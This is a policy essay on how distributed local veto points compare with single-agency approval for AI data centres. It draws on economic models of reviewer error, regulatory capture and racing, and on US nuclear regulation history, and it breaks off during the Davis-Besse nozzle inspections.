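# Whether Distributed Veto Points Help or Harm Safety During a Rapid AI Buildout

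## Veto points, one-stop approval and the AI buildout

A veto point is a body that can stop a project on its own by refusing to approve it. The term comes from political science. In 1990 Ellen Immergut used it for the places in policymaking where opponents can block a change, and *Veto Points Revisited*, an article on welfare reform, keeps that definition. The idea also fits construction fairly well. For example, a county board that can reject a rezoning request is a veto point for any project that needs the rezoning.

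Under one-stop approval, one body decides, and its decision replaces or overrides those of other bodies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that oversees interstate gas and electricity, comes close to this when it approves the entire route of a gas pipeline that crosses state lines. People have long argued over whether one-stop approval or many veto points is safer for hazardous projects. Many veto points give the public several chances to stop a dangerous project, but also to stop a useful one or push a dangerous one into a neighboring county. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence because American companies are building the computing facilities behind it very quickly, and state and local bodies approve most of those facilities.

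Preemption means a higher level of government displacing the rules or decisions of a lower one. *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a West Virginia law that bars counties and cities from limiting data centers "in any way". Regulatory capture means a regulator coming to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. A pipeline safety office would be captured if it let pipeline companies draft its inspection rules and stopped asking whether the rules protected anyone. Racing pressure is the incentive to cut safety or review because a rival firm, place or country may get there first. West Virginia's legislators cited competition with China as one reason for overriding local governments.

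### Who can say no in the United States

American states have a broad authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no general power like this and needs a specific grant in the Constitution, such as its authority over commerce between states. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), a legal survey of local building pauses, traces every zoning ordinance and building code in the country to the states' police power.

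As a result, large projects face several layers of approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, initially for up to 40 years, and FERC certifies interstate gas pipelines. States make most other energy decisions, according to *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. They approve most power plants and transmission lines, decide where carbon dioxide pipelines may run, and approve the rates that local electric utilities charge. They also issue most of the permits required by federal air and water laws, so state officials often decide whether a developer has met a federal requirement.

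Some of those state decisions are veto points inside a federal process, so pure one-stop approval is hard to find in the United States. FERC cannot license a private hydropower dam until the state has certified that the dam will meet water quality requirements. A state can also object that a project conflicts with its coastal policies, and the federal agency then cannot grant its permit unless the Secretary of Commerce overrides the objection.

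Counties and cities control zoning, the rules on which uses are allowed on which land. This gives them a lot of influence over data centers, because each one occupies a single site and so falls mostly under state and local siting decisions. No federal agency issues a general permit for data centers, though some parts of a project, such as a new reactor beside the data center, need federal approval.

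Localities hold only the powers their state gives them. In *Hunter v. City of Pittsburgh* (1907), the Supreme Court held that a state may modify or withdraw a city's powers "at its pleasure". By Bommarito's count, about 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers that the state has granted or that its purposes plainly require, and courts resolve doubts against it. Under the alternative, home rule, a locality may act unless the state forbids it, but this authority also comes from the state's constitution or statutes.

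Loudoun County, Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it could not lawfully impose a blanket moratorium, meaning a temporary ban on new approvals of a kind of project, because Virginia follows Dillon's Rule strictly. It took a slower path instead. It stopped allowing data centers "by right", a status under which a proposal that meets the written rules needs no discretionary approval, and started requiring a special exception for each one. In effect, this made the county a veto point over each project.

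Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or by implication through the statute's structure and purpose (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Preemption*). Executive orders have less power over state law. The Trump administration has issued orders to speed up data center permits, but these do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities, according to Scarboro and Miller (2026), *Federal AI Data Center Policy Meets Resistance from State Lawmakers*.

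Congress could go further by overriding state and local limits on data centers, either entirely or only where they add to or differ from federal rules, according to a summary by the website Legis1 of a September 2026 Congressional Research Service report. It could also set a national minimum standard that states may exceed, as it did in the Clean Air Act. No court has directly decided whether data centers fall under Congress's commerce power, and Davidson (2026) reports in *Some lawmakers wants to rein in data centers. It's not that simple* that analysts regard the extent of federal authority as untested.

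### What companies are building

A data center is a building that houses, powers and cools large numbers of computer servers. In AI, servers are used both to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until the model performs well on its training data. This usually takes many linked chips weeks or months. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in about 57 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2025). Running a model means using the finished weights to answer users, which is easier to spread over many sites than training.

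Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the 2026 capital spending plans of five companies and reached as much as $828 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet at most $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta at most $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, at most $88 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the same companies without SpaceX, and their combined plans rose from a little over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October.

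Utilities and the officials who regulate them have a good deal of practical influence over the pace of building, because a project that has cleared zoning can still have to wait for power. Most data centers buy their electricity from the local utility, and new power plants and lines typically take several years longer to build than the data center does. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026) cites a Department of Energy study that put data centers at about 4.7% of US electricity use in 2024 and projected 9.5% to 15.3% by 2030, though some analysts think such projections tend to be too high.

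### The building and the model

A veto can apply to a data center or to the AI model that runs in it. These vetoes are fairly easy to separate, even though a large model needs a large data center.

If a county refuses a data center, the developer loses the site, the time and the money it spent on the application. It keeps the money for the servers, which are most of the cost. Google told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, and 35% to data centers. If that split is typical, a local refusal affects the smaller part of the investment, and the company can spend the rest elsewhere.

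The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that wants a national moratorium on data centers, describes a project that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affected the same people's air and water. This is jurisdiction shopping, in which a developer chooses the place most likely to approve its project. The group has an interest in the example, but jurisdiction shopping works the same way regardless of anyone's politics. Cloud computing makes it even easier, because users and AI developers can reach distant data centers over the internet. A company without a data center in one county can rent capacity in another, and people in the county that refused can still use the resulting model.

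Local refusals can still affect models. If enough places refuse, computing capacity grows more slowly, and frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) need a lot of it. Some people want to block data centers for that reason, and others think the tactic is a mistake. But blocking data centers affects models only by making computing capacity scarcer, whether the developers are careful or reckless.

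Data center permits normally cover land, power, water and noise. When commissioners in DeKalb County, Georgia, paused data center development for 100 days in July 2025, their resolution cited diesel generator emissions, water demand, stormwater, noise and possible increases in electric rates. Virginia's environmental agency reported that the vast majority of the air permits it had issued to data centers were for backup diesel engines. *State Regulation of Data Centers*, by the law firm WilmerHale, lists energy, water, environmental standards, zoning, labor and security as the subjects of state and local rules. Permit reviews generally don't consider what the servers will compute, so a planning board would ask much the same questions about a building's cooling fans whether it held payroll records or a frontier model. State AI safety laws and federal proposals deal with the models, largely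 apart from this permit system.

### Refusing a project and stopping one

The timing of a veto matters as much as its target. A refusal before start denies permission to a project not yet built or switched on, while a stop order suspends or ends one already running. A body can hold one power without the other, so it is easy to overrate a regulator by looking only at the power it has.

The Clean Air Act requires separate permits for building and operating major sources of pollution. A developer who wants to build a large gas plant for a data center needs a preconstruction permit, which officials can refuse before construction starts. Once the plant is running, it also needs an operating permit, which must be renewed at least every five years. The operating permit gives officials recurring leverage over an existing plant, but only over its emissions. Officials could use it to restrict a data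 center's generators, and the servers would keep running if they had power from another source.

Local governments have far more options at the start of a project than after it opens. Bommarito advises officials who draft a moratorium to exempt, at minimum, existing operations and projects that already have permits, because owners with established rights may otherwise sue, claiming that the government took their property without paying for it.

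A 2025 Texas law comes closer to a stop order by making data centers accept that they may lose grid power first when electricity runs short. Grid operators need the authority to cut them off to prevent blackouts, but it was never meant as a check on AI. Data centers also have backup generators to keep their servers running when grid power is cut.

For a model, refusal before start would mean denying a company permission to train or release it. A stop order would mean making the company end a training run or withdraw a model already in use. Withdrawal can work while the company holds the only copies. Once it has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded them, and an order to the company cannot recover those copies. Decisions before release therefore matter more than comparable decisions about a building, which its owner can still close.

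### Three questions and three comparisons

Comparing distributed veto points with one-stop approval requires asking the same three questions of each case. Who could halt a dangerous project, both before it started and while it ran? How easily did companies capture the people whose approval they needed? How did people find and correct mistakes under pressure to move fast?

Adding reviewers changes which mistakes get made, so the number of vetoes alone doesn't settle the question about halting. Either system could plausibly be more prone to capture. A national agency gives an industry a single target to win over, but it can also afford expert staff. A rural county may have only a handful of planners to review a proposal like Project Bolt, a Pennsylvania data center complex with 18 buildings and a projected cost of $15 billion. Thirty-eight states offer data centers some kind of tax incentive,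 according to The Regulatory Review, so many of the governments with a say over these projects are also competing to attract them. A single regulator can correct a bad rule everywhere at once if it notices the problem, while separate jurisdictions can spot each other's errors if someone compares their results.

AI's record is too short to settle these questions, but older industries offer some evidence. Nuclear power is the clearest American case of a single federal safety regulator that controls both the start and the operation of a facility, yet some states have stopped plants. The analogy is limited because someone can copy a model's weights overnight and run them in another country, which is impossible with a reactor.

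Pipelines offer a nearly controlled comparison, because interstate gas lines go through FERC while carbon dioxide lines need approval state by state. Experts whom Bloomberg Law interviewed, in a piece posted by the law firm Bracewell (2026), already point to gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents for federal preemption of local data center bans. The power-line precedent is weaker than it sounds, because FERC can approve a line over a state's refusal only in areas that the Department of Energy has designated, and as of December 2025 the department had finalized none. Pipelines are also an imperfect guide to data centers. A pipeline needs every mile of its route, so one firm refusal in the middle can stop it or force a detour, whereas a data center needs only one parcel of land, and a developer whom one county turns away can try the next.

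In telecommunications, local governments decide where cell towers may stand and a federal standard limits the towers' radio emissions, so a town can object to a tower's location but cannot set its own safety limit. Some people want roughly this division for AI, with national rules on safety and local control of land. But an engineer can measure a tower's emissions and check them against a numerical limit, and there is no equivalent number for a frontier model. Its developers and outside testers have to infer how it will behave from samples of its behavior in tests, and a federal standard for models would have to rest on that kind of evidence.

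## How the number of approvals changes which mistakes get made

A reviewer can mistakenly refuse a good project or approve a bad one. Requiring more reviewers to agree makes the first mistake more common and the second rarer. Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) presents a small economic model of this trade-off.

In the model, a reviewer passes a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with a lower probability p₂, because reviewers are fallible but do better than guessing. They judge independently and tell each other only yes or no. If n reviewers must all approve, a good project gets through with probability p₁ⁿ and a bad one with probability p₂ⁿ.

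Suppose a fairly competent reviewer approves 90% of good projects and 30% of bad ones (p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, both invented numbers). If three such reviewers must all approve a project, 73% of good projects pass and only 2.7% of bad ones do.

Sah and Stiglitz call an arrangement a "hierarchy" when every reviewer must approve a proposal, because they picture the proposal moving up through the levels of an organization. They call it a "polyarchy" when any single approval is enough. A hierarchy in their sense has many veto points, so a data center that needs approval from a county, a state agency and a utility commission faces a hierarchy even though none of the three has authority over the others. A central office where one official decides alone counts as a single reviewer.

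A second veto matters only for projects that the first reviewer approves and the second refuses, so it helps if those projects would do damage on average and does harm if they would be worth building. Let α be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good project, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a reviewer approves a good project and a bad one. Requiring a second approval is worthwhile when αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) is smaller than (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂).

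With the numbers above, a second veto stops another 21% of all bad projects and 9% of all good ones. If half the projects are good and the stakes are equal, the second veto is clearly worth adding. A third stops another 6.3% of the bad projects and 8.1% of the good ones, so under the same assumptions it does more harm than good. Each extra reviewer has fewer bad projects left to catch but almost as many good ones to refuse by mistake.

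Higher stakes justify more vetoes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) shows that the best number of approval levels rises as the mix of projects gets worse or the loss from a bad one grows. In the example, if reviews cost nothing, the best number is two when gains and losses are equal, six when a bad project loses 100 times what a good one gains, and nine when it loses 1,000 times as much. Nine vetoes would refuse 61% of good projects. Someone who thinks a project could cause a catastrophe can accept refusing that many, but the best number of vetoes grows slowly, by about two for each tenfold rise in the loss.

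### Trying again in the next county

All of this assumes that a refusal is final. With jurisdiction shopping, a developer refused in one county can try another, so a project needs every required approval within a county but only one county that grants them all. Sah and Stiglitz also cover this case, and compare it loosely to a market economy, in which one firm may still back an idea that another has rejected.

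If each place requires n approvals, a project gets through one place with probability pⁿ. It fails in all m places with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one place approves it is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. The table uses the same reviewers as before.

| Arrangement | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One national reviewer, no second try | 90% | 30% |
| Three local reviewers, 1 place to try | 73% | 2.7% |
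| Three local reviewers, 2 places | 93% | 5.3% |
| Three local reviewers, 13 places | over 99.9% | 30% |
| Three local reviewers, 20 places | over 99.9% | 42% |
| Three local reviewers, 50 places | over 99.9% | 75% |

With a little jurisdiction shopping, the local system does better than the single national reviewer at both approving good projects and rejecting bad ones. If a developer can try two places, a good project refused by mistake gets a second chance, while a bad one still has to get past three more people. Sah and Stiglitz prove that some combination of n approvals per place and m places always does better than one reviewer. In their model a designer chooses m, but in American siting the developer does. With 13 places to try, the approval rate for bad projects is back up to the single reviewer's 30%, and the country has more than 3,000 counties.

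Fees and delays keep m down, and they weigh far more on bad projects, which in this example need an average of 37 applications to win one approval, against 1.4 for good projects. Sah and Stiglitz also note that delay can destroy a project's value when a competitor may get there first, as in a patent race. However, a company planning to spend billions of dollars on a site can afford many applications and can file several at once. Geography limits m more firmly for pipelines, which face a large n and have very few alternative routes.

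Developers also learn from reviews. In Sah and Stiglitz (1984), *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, inventors try to come up with projects that reviewers are likely to accept. This can be the best effect of a review, as when a developer swaps noisy generators for quiet ones before applying. But developers can also learn what reassures commissioners without making anything safer, and p₂ then rises with practice.

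A national agency could also put every application through three independent internal reviews. It would then approve only 2.7% of bad projects, and rejected developers could not apply elsewhere. It would also permanently refuse 27% of good projects. Under the model's assumptions, this is the safest arrangement in the comparison, so the safety case for distributed vetoes has to rest on something those assumptions leave out. The most likely candidate is the difficulty of keeping reviews independent when the reviewers share a boss, training and files.

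### When reviewers share their mistakes

Separate local bodies may also lose their independence, for example if three of them read the same study, which the developer paid for. Suppose the three reviewers in a county reach one common judgment half the time, as if they were one person, and judge independently the other half. A bad project then passes 30% of the time in the first case and 2.7% in the second, or about 16% overall, which is about six times the rate for fully independent reviewers.

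Shopping among counties makes this much worse if reviewers within a county share the same mistake but each county's mistake is different. At least one of two counties would then approve 30% of bad projects, as many as the national reviewer, and at least one of thirteen would approve 90%. If reviewers in every county instead rely on the same study, the developer gains less by moving on, because the next county will object for the same reason as the first. If all reviewers share one judgment half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, 20 counties pass 36% of bad projects, slightly fewer than if every reviewer always judged independently.

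Counties can also learn from each other's refusals, which the model rules out. A board that knows three neighbors have refused a proposal has a reason to examine it more closely. If boards routinely heard about earlier refusals and responded this way, the odds of approval would fall with each attempt, and the formula would overstate the chance that shopping among counties succeeds.

Adding reviewers doesn't help separate dangerous projects from safe ones when the reviewers are looking for something else. Data center reviews don't consider what the servers will compute, so for the danger that a model might pose, p₂ probably equals p₁. Ten such reviewers, each passing 90% of projects for reasons unrelated to AI, would together pass 35% of both the dangerous projects and the safe ones. One reviewer who could recognize the danger, with the error rates used above, would pass 30% of the dangerous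 projects and 90% of the safe ones.

When p₂ equals p₁, a second veto helps only if the average project does more harm than good. Someone who believes this about AI data centers can consistently want more vetoes of any kind, because on that view any refusal helps. For everyone else, noise and water reviews are no use as a check on AI, though they may still be worth having to address noise and water problems.

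Sah and Stiglitz also assume that all reviewers want the same thing and disagree only in their judgment, but local and national officials may want different things. If a project brings tax revenue to one county and spreads its risks over the whole country, county officials can approve it with a full understanding of those risks, and more careful review wouldn't change their decision.

### Splitting regulators to resist capture

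Economists have a well-developed argument that dividing power among regulators makes them harder to capture. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models self-interested regulators to whom a firm may offer something in return for lenient treatment. Splitting tasks and information among several regulators leaves each with less discretion to use in such a deal. Separation works as a kind of commitment, because the government arranges in advance for side deals to be worth less. The result depends on the kind of deal, and it holds when regulators make only safe offers, meaning ones that the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

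Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010) explain in *The Public Management of Risk* that each regulator has only part of the information and doesn't know what the other has learned. Neither can tell exactly how much its silence is worth to the firm, so the regulators strike poor bargains with it.

Their own model is more relevant to dangerous projects. A firm decides whether to spend money on safety, one official may inspect before any accident, and one may investigate afterwards. If the same official does both jobs, the firm can spread its bribes over more occasions. The model assumes large bribes are disproportionately hard to hide, so spreading them makes corruption cheaper. A separate investigator may later uncover both the neglected safety work and the deal that covered it up, which makes the first official harder to bribe. When the jobs are split, preventing capture costs less and investigations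 happen more often.

Hiriart and colleagues describe how Canada's Department of Transport used to set safety standards, license airlines and run airports while also investigating crashes, including ones in which its own rules might have been at fault. Concern about its independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board. The US Department of Energy did the opposite when it merged the office that guided its sites on safety with the one that oversaw safety, and Hiriart and colleagues doubt that this was wise.

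In both models, the officials share authority over the same firm, which has to get around all of them. Separate counties are different because each can approve a whole project within its borders, and the developer needs only one. If each of 20 counties had an independent 5% chance of being controlled by a developer, the chance that at least one was would be 64%. So the case for splitting regulators supports several checks on each site, but not giving a developer many places to look for a friendly board.

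Small regulators may also be easier to capture, even without anything illegal happening. A rural board often has to rely on the developer for technical facts, and one large taxpayer can change the county's whole budget. But winning over a national agency would be worth far more to an industry, so companies would presumably spend far more on trying.

Several regulators with power over one project can also do damage if they are all corrupt. Hiriart and colleagues cite Shleifer and Vishny's (1993) argument that officials who each set their own bribe, ignoring the others, demand too much in total. They think this argument may be convincing where institutions are weak. Where institutions are stronger, something similar could happen legally if each board attached its own costly conditions to a permit. Those conditions would burden good and bad projects alike.

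### Vetoes on starting and vetoes on stopping

Veto players are the people or bodies that must agree before the status quo can change. Tsebelis (1995) argues in *Decision Making in Political Systems* that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. The theory is about legislation, but it also applies to projects if one keeps track of what the status quo is.

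Vetoes preserve the status quo, so their effect changes once a plant is built. Before construction, any veto can stop the plant from being built. Once it is running, if several bodies must agree to shut it down, any one of them can keep it open.

The same reviewers can therefore be a strong check or a weak one, depending on how many must agree to stop a facility. Suppose three officials watch a running facility and, as before, each recognizes a real danger 70% of the time and raises a false alarm over a safe facility 10% of the time. If any one of them can order a stop, they will stop a dangerous facility 97% of the time, but also a safe one 27% of the time. If all three must agree, they will stop a dangerous facility 34% of the time and a safe one 0.1% of the time. A law that gives three bodies a veto over opening a facility may let any one of them close it, require all three to agree, or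 give that power to someone else.

New safety rules face the same difficulty. A federal statute needs approval from the House, the Senate and the president, and in practice it needs 60 of the 100 senators because a minority can otherwise filibuster. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) therefore treats the Senate as a body that decides by supermajority. These requirements make it hard for Congress to pass a national minimum standard for frontier models, and just as hard to pass a law that preempts the states.

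Tsebelis doesn't say whether stability is good, because that depends on whether one likes the status quo. People who worry about AI may well want strong vetoes over new data centers and weak ones over new safety laws, without contradicting themselves. Stability may also lead judges and officials to make policy themselves when a legislature can't act.

Counting signatures overstates the number of real vetoes. Under Tsebelis's "absorption rule", a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no further constraint. A French president from the same camp as the parliamentary majority hardly constrains it. But when President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its government decrees, and the majority had to pass the same measures as ordinary laws. Similarly, a state agency and the governor who picks its head may act as a single veto player even when both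 must sign.

### Racing pressure

Reviewers under pressure to be quick may lower their standards, which raises p₂. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

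Suppose there are n teams, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s times e. The same cut raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

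With μ and enmity (e) both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still run a 60% risk of disaster.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk drops from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

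Counties that compete for investment are somewhat like these teams. A county's power supply and land are its capability, and the strictness of its review is its safety level. Counties with similar sites have the strongest reason to weaken their review, since a slightly faster permit may decide which of them wins. A county that has little need for the project can be strict. The comparison is loose because every team in the model loses everything in a disaster. If a county weakens its review of well water, its own residents drink the water, whereas the risks of a frontier AI model fall mostly on people elsewhere. Competition between counties therefore seems more likely to weaken their attention to the risks of frontier AI than to the safety of their water.

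Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race in their model more dangerous, with the risk lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is. In more recent models, information makes the race safer because firms can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms push a technology forward until each stops for good, and the risk of disaster rises as they go. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will prefer to stop too. If the firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, or have too little trust in each other's rationality, both may race until disaster is certain.

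*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or holding back can persist, and at high risk racing cannot. Holding back is harder when firms keep new capabilities secret, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

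Who should hold the vetoes depends partly on who can monitor the firms, because restraint between firms requires someone to see quickly what all of them are doing. A county sees only one building, while a national agency with inspectors in every leading company could see the whole domestic race. But the agency would have the same trouble monitoring foreign rivals that a county has monitoring the next county.

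Restraint may also be impossible if coming second is bad enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage, and players race however large the shared catastrophe is. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits, so it has something to lose. The disagreement is largely about how much a lagging AI company would still be worth, which nobody knows yet.

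### Whether to centralize

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examined a similar choice for international bodies. They looked at the record of trade, environmental and arms agreements and weighed six considerations, most of which also apply to a single country.

A single central body has advantages in political power and efficiency. Scattered organizations compete for the same few technical experts and sometimes work against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and amending it took decades.

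Slowness and brittleness count against centralizing. Trade talks among 19 countries took eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986 grew to 125 parties and took 91 months. A central body also gives lobbyists a single target, though Cihon and colleagues point out that powerful interests can afford to send people to every one of many small forums, while poorer groups can't.

They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, since strict agreements attract few members and broad ones tend to be weak. This trade-off mostly disappears inside the United States, because a federal law binds every state whether or not the state agrees to it. It partly returns in Congress, where sponsors may have to weaken a bill to get 60 votes in the Senate.

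The remaining two considerations, policy coordination and forum shopping, can favor either a central body or separate ones. A central body can keep rules consistent, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate well without one and try out more ideas. Forum shopping helps powerful states escape rules, but it has also helped people make them. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow negotiation and got a ban through a separate treaty. The formula for projects that try many places also applies to safety rules. If each of 50 state legislatures had a 5% chance of adopting some rule in a given year, the chance that at least one would adopt it would be 92%. That state's rule would cover only the companies the state can reach.

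Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. The number of federal veto players makes this a serious worry in the United States. If Congress replaced state authority with a weak federal regulator, the House, 60 senators and the president would probably all have to agree to repair it, and the states could do nothing in the meantime. One remedy that Cihon and colleagues mention is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it, so the weak regulator would need those same approvals to continue.

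## Nuclear power in the United States: one federal safety regulator

Since 1954, one federal agency at a time has decided whether a civilian nuclear reactor is safe enough to build and run. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a five-member body that also ran the country's nuclear weapons program. According to the *History* page of its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the growth of a private nuclear industry "an urgent national goal". The act required the AEC both to encourage that industry and to protect the public from radiation. According to the same page, the AEC tried to write safety rules that would not hold back the industry's growth.

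This differs from ordinary regulatory capture because Congress had already made the industry's growth part of the AEC's job, so companies did not have to win the agency over. The AEC also had a lot of growth to manage. *Federal and State Responsibilities*, a law article from the early 1970s, counted 22 working nuclear plants and 55 under construction, and cited projections that reactors would make up 40% of the country's generating plants by 1990.

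### Minnesota's stricter limits

Reactors release small amounts of radioactive gas and water in normal operation. When the utility Northern States Power built a reactor at Monticello, Minnesota, the AEC's permit capped those releases. Minnesota's Pollution Control Agency then set much lower caps, and the company sued. Both sides agreed that the plant met the federal limits. Minnesota argued that states have always protected their residents' health and that the Atomic Energy Act had not taken this power away.

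In *Northern States Power Co. v. Minnesota* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled for the company, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without an opinion. The act did not expressly bar state limits, so the court inferred preemption from the act's structure and purpose. Section 274, which Congress added in 1959, lets the federal agency hand some duties to states but requires it to keep control of reactors. It also preserves the states' power to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation. The court concluded that states could not regulate the radiation hazards of reactors. It worried that states might otherwise be so protective that they stifled an industry Congress wanted.

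*Preemption Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a later comment in the Environmental Law Reporter, notes that Congress deliberately left the courts to decide how far federal preemption extended beyond radiation hazards. This left room for states to refuse reactors on other grounds, such as cost.

Minnesota lost its veto, but the federal limits tightened. In 1970 the AEC began requiring operators to keep releases as low as practicable, a rule that later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. In June 1971, while the Minnesota case was on appeal, the AEC proposed numerical targets for reactor design, and the NRC adopted a version of them in 1975. One target holds the yearly whole-body dose that a neighbor gets from a reactor's gas releases to about 5 millirem (a unit of radiation dose). The general legal limit for a member of the public was then 500 millirem, and the NRC cut it to 100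 in 1991.

It is hard to know how much of this Minnesota caused. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, were publicly attacking the federal limits in the same years. But the state's lower caps at least forced the AEC to explain in public why its own were much higher, and the AEC soon stopped defending the old numbers.

### States that take over federal duties

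Section 274 also lets a governor sign an agreement under which the state licenses and inspects most users of radioactive materials, such as hospitals that treat cancer with radiation and factories that use radioactive gauges. Kentucky became the first of these Agreement States in 1962, and there are now about 40, but the NRC still regulates the reactors in all of them.

The state's program must protect public health adequately and be compatible with the NRC's. On basic matters such as dose limits, the state's rules must be nearly identical to the NRC's. On some other matters, they must be at least as strict and may be stricter. The NRC reviews each state program every few years and can take the authority back if the state does the job badly.

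This arrangement largely prevents jurisdiction shopping, since a company gains little by moving to a state with nearly the same rules. It suits thousands of small licensees whose hazards are familiar and whose radiation doses an inspector can measure. But a state would have to hire specialists in metallurgy, accident modeling and a dozen other fields to inspect just one or two reactors.

### How the AEC lost its promotional half

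The fuel in a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel may melt. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested such a system on a small mock-up, and most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The AEC issued interim standards for emergency cooling. Groups opposing individual plants challenged them, so the agency held national hearings from January 1972 into 1973.

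The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped cross-examine the AEC's witnesses. Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they and their colleagues doubted the standards, and that their superiors had heard these doubts. The AEC division that paid for much of the safety research was also developing the next generation of reactors, so it had a reason to spend its money on those reactors instead.

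The AEC tightened the standards somewhat at the end of 1973, for example by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. The hearings damaged the AEC's reputation more than they changed its standards. Even when its safety judgments were sound, outsiders had no good way to tell whether its enthusiasm for reactors had influenced them.

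Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission by purpose in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. In January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and became the one body responsible for reactor safety. A separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power.

### From two licenses to one

For decades a company needed two federal approvals. It first got a construction permit, based on the site and a preliminary design, and when the plant was nearly finished it applied for an operating license. Opponents could ask for a hearing at both stages.

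The second step let regulators examine the plant as built. In January 1984, a licensing board refused to let the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois operate because it lacked confidence in the owner's quality control. An appeal board reopened the case, and after more inspections and hearings the plant got its license that October. But a late refusal can strand billions of dollars of investment, so investors fear it and officials are reluctant to issue one.

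In 1989 the NRC created the combined license, which Congress endorsed in 1992. The NRC reviews the site and the finished design together, holds the main hearing before construction, and issues one license to build and operate. The license lists the inspections and tests the plant must undergo and the results it must achieve. Before the owner loads fuel, the NRC checks that the plant has passed them, and opponents can get another hearing only by showing that it probably has not. Most of the power to refuse a plant therefore comes before construction, when refusal wastes less money, but regulators must commit themselves before they have seen the plant.

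The older route is still available, and some developers of new designs prefer it because they can start building before the design is final. In 2024, for example, TerraPower applied for a construction permit for its reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming.

### Davis-Besse and the stop order

The NRC can also order a running plant to shut down. The best-documented test of that power took place at Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio. The steel lid of its reactor vessel is about six inches thick, and 69 metal tubes, called nozzles, pass through it to guide the control rods. Between November 2000 and April 2001, operators found cracked nozzles at four other reactors. At two of them, some cracks ran around the nozzle. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure can blow the nozzle out of the lid and let cooling water escape through the hole.

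In August 2001, the NRC told the owners of all 69 reactors of this general type to report on their nozzles. It put 12 of them in the two highest-risk groups and asked their owners either to inspect by December 31 or to explain why waiting was safe. An inspection required a shutdown. By late November, ten owners had inspected or agreed to do so on time, and one had a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its scheduled refueling at the end of March. Inspections had already found cracks in all six other reactors from the same manufacturer.

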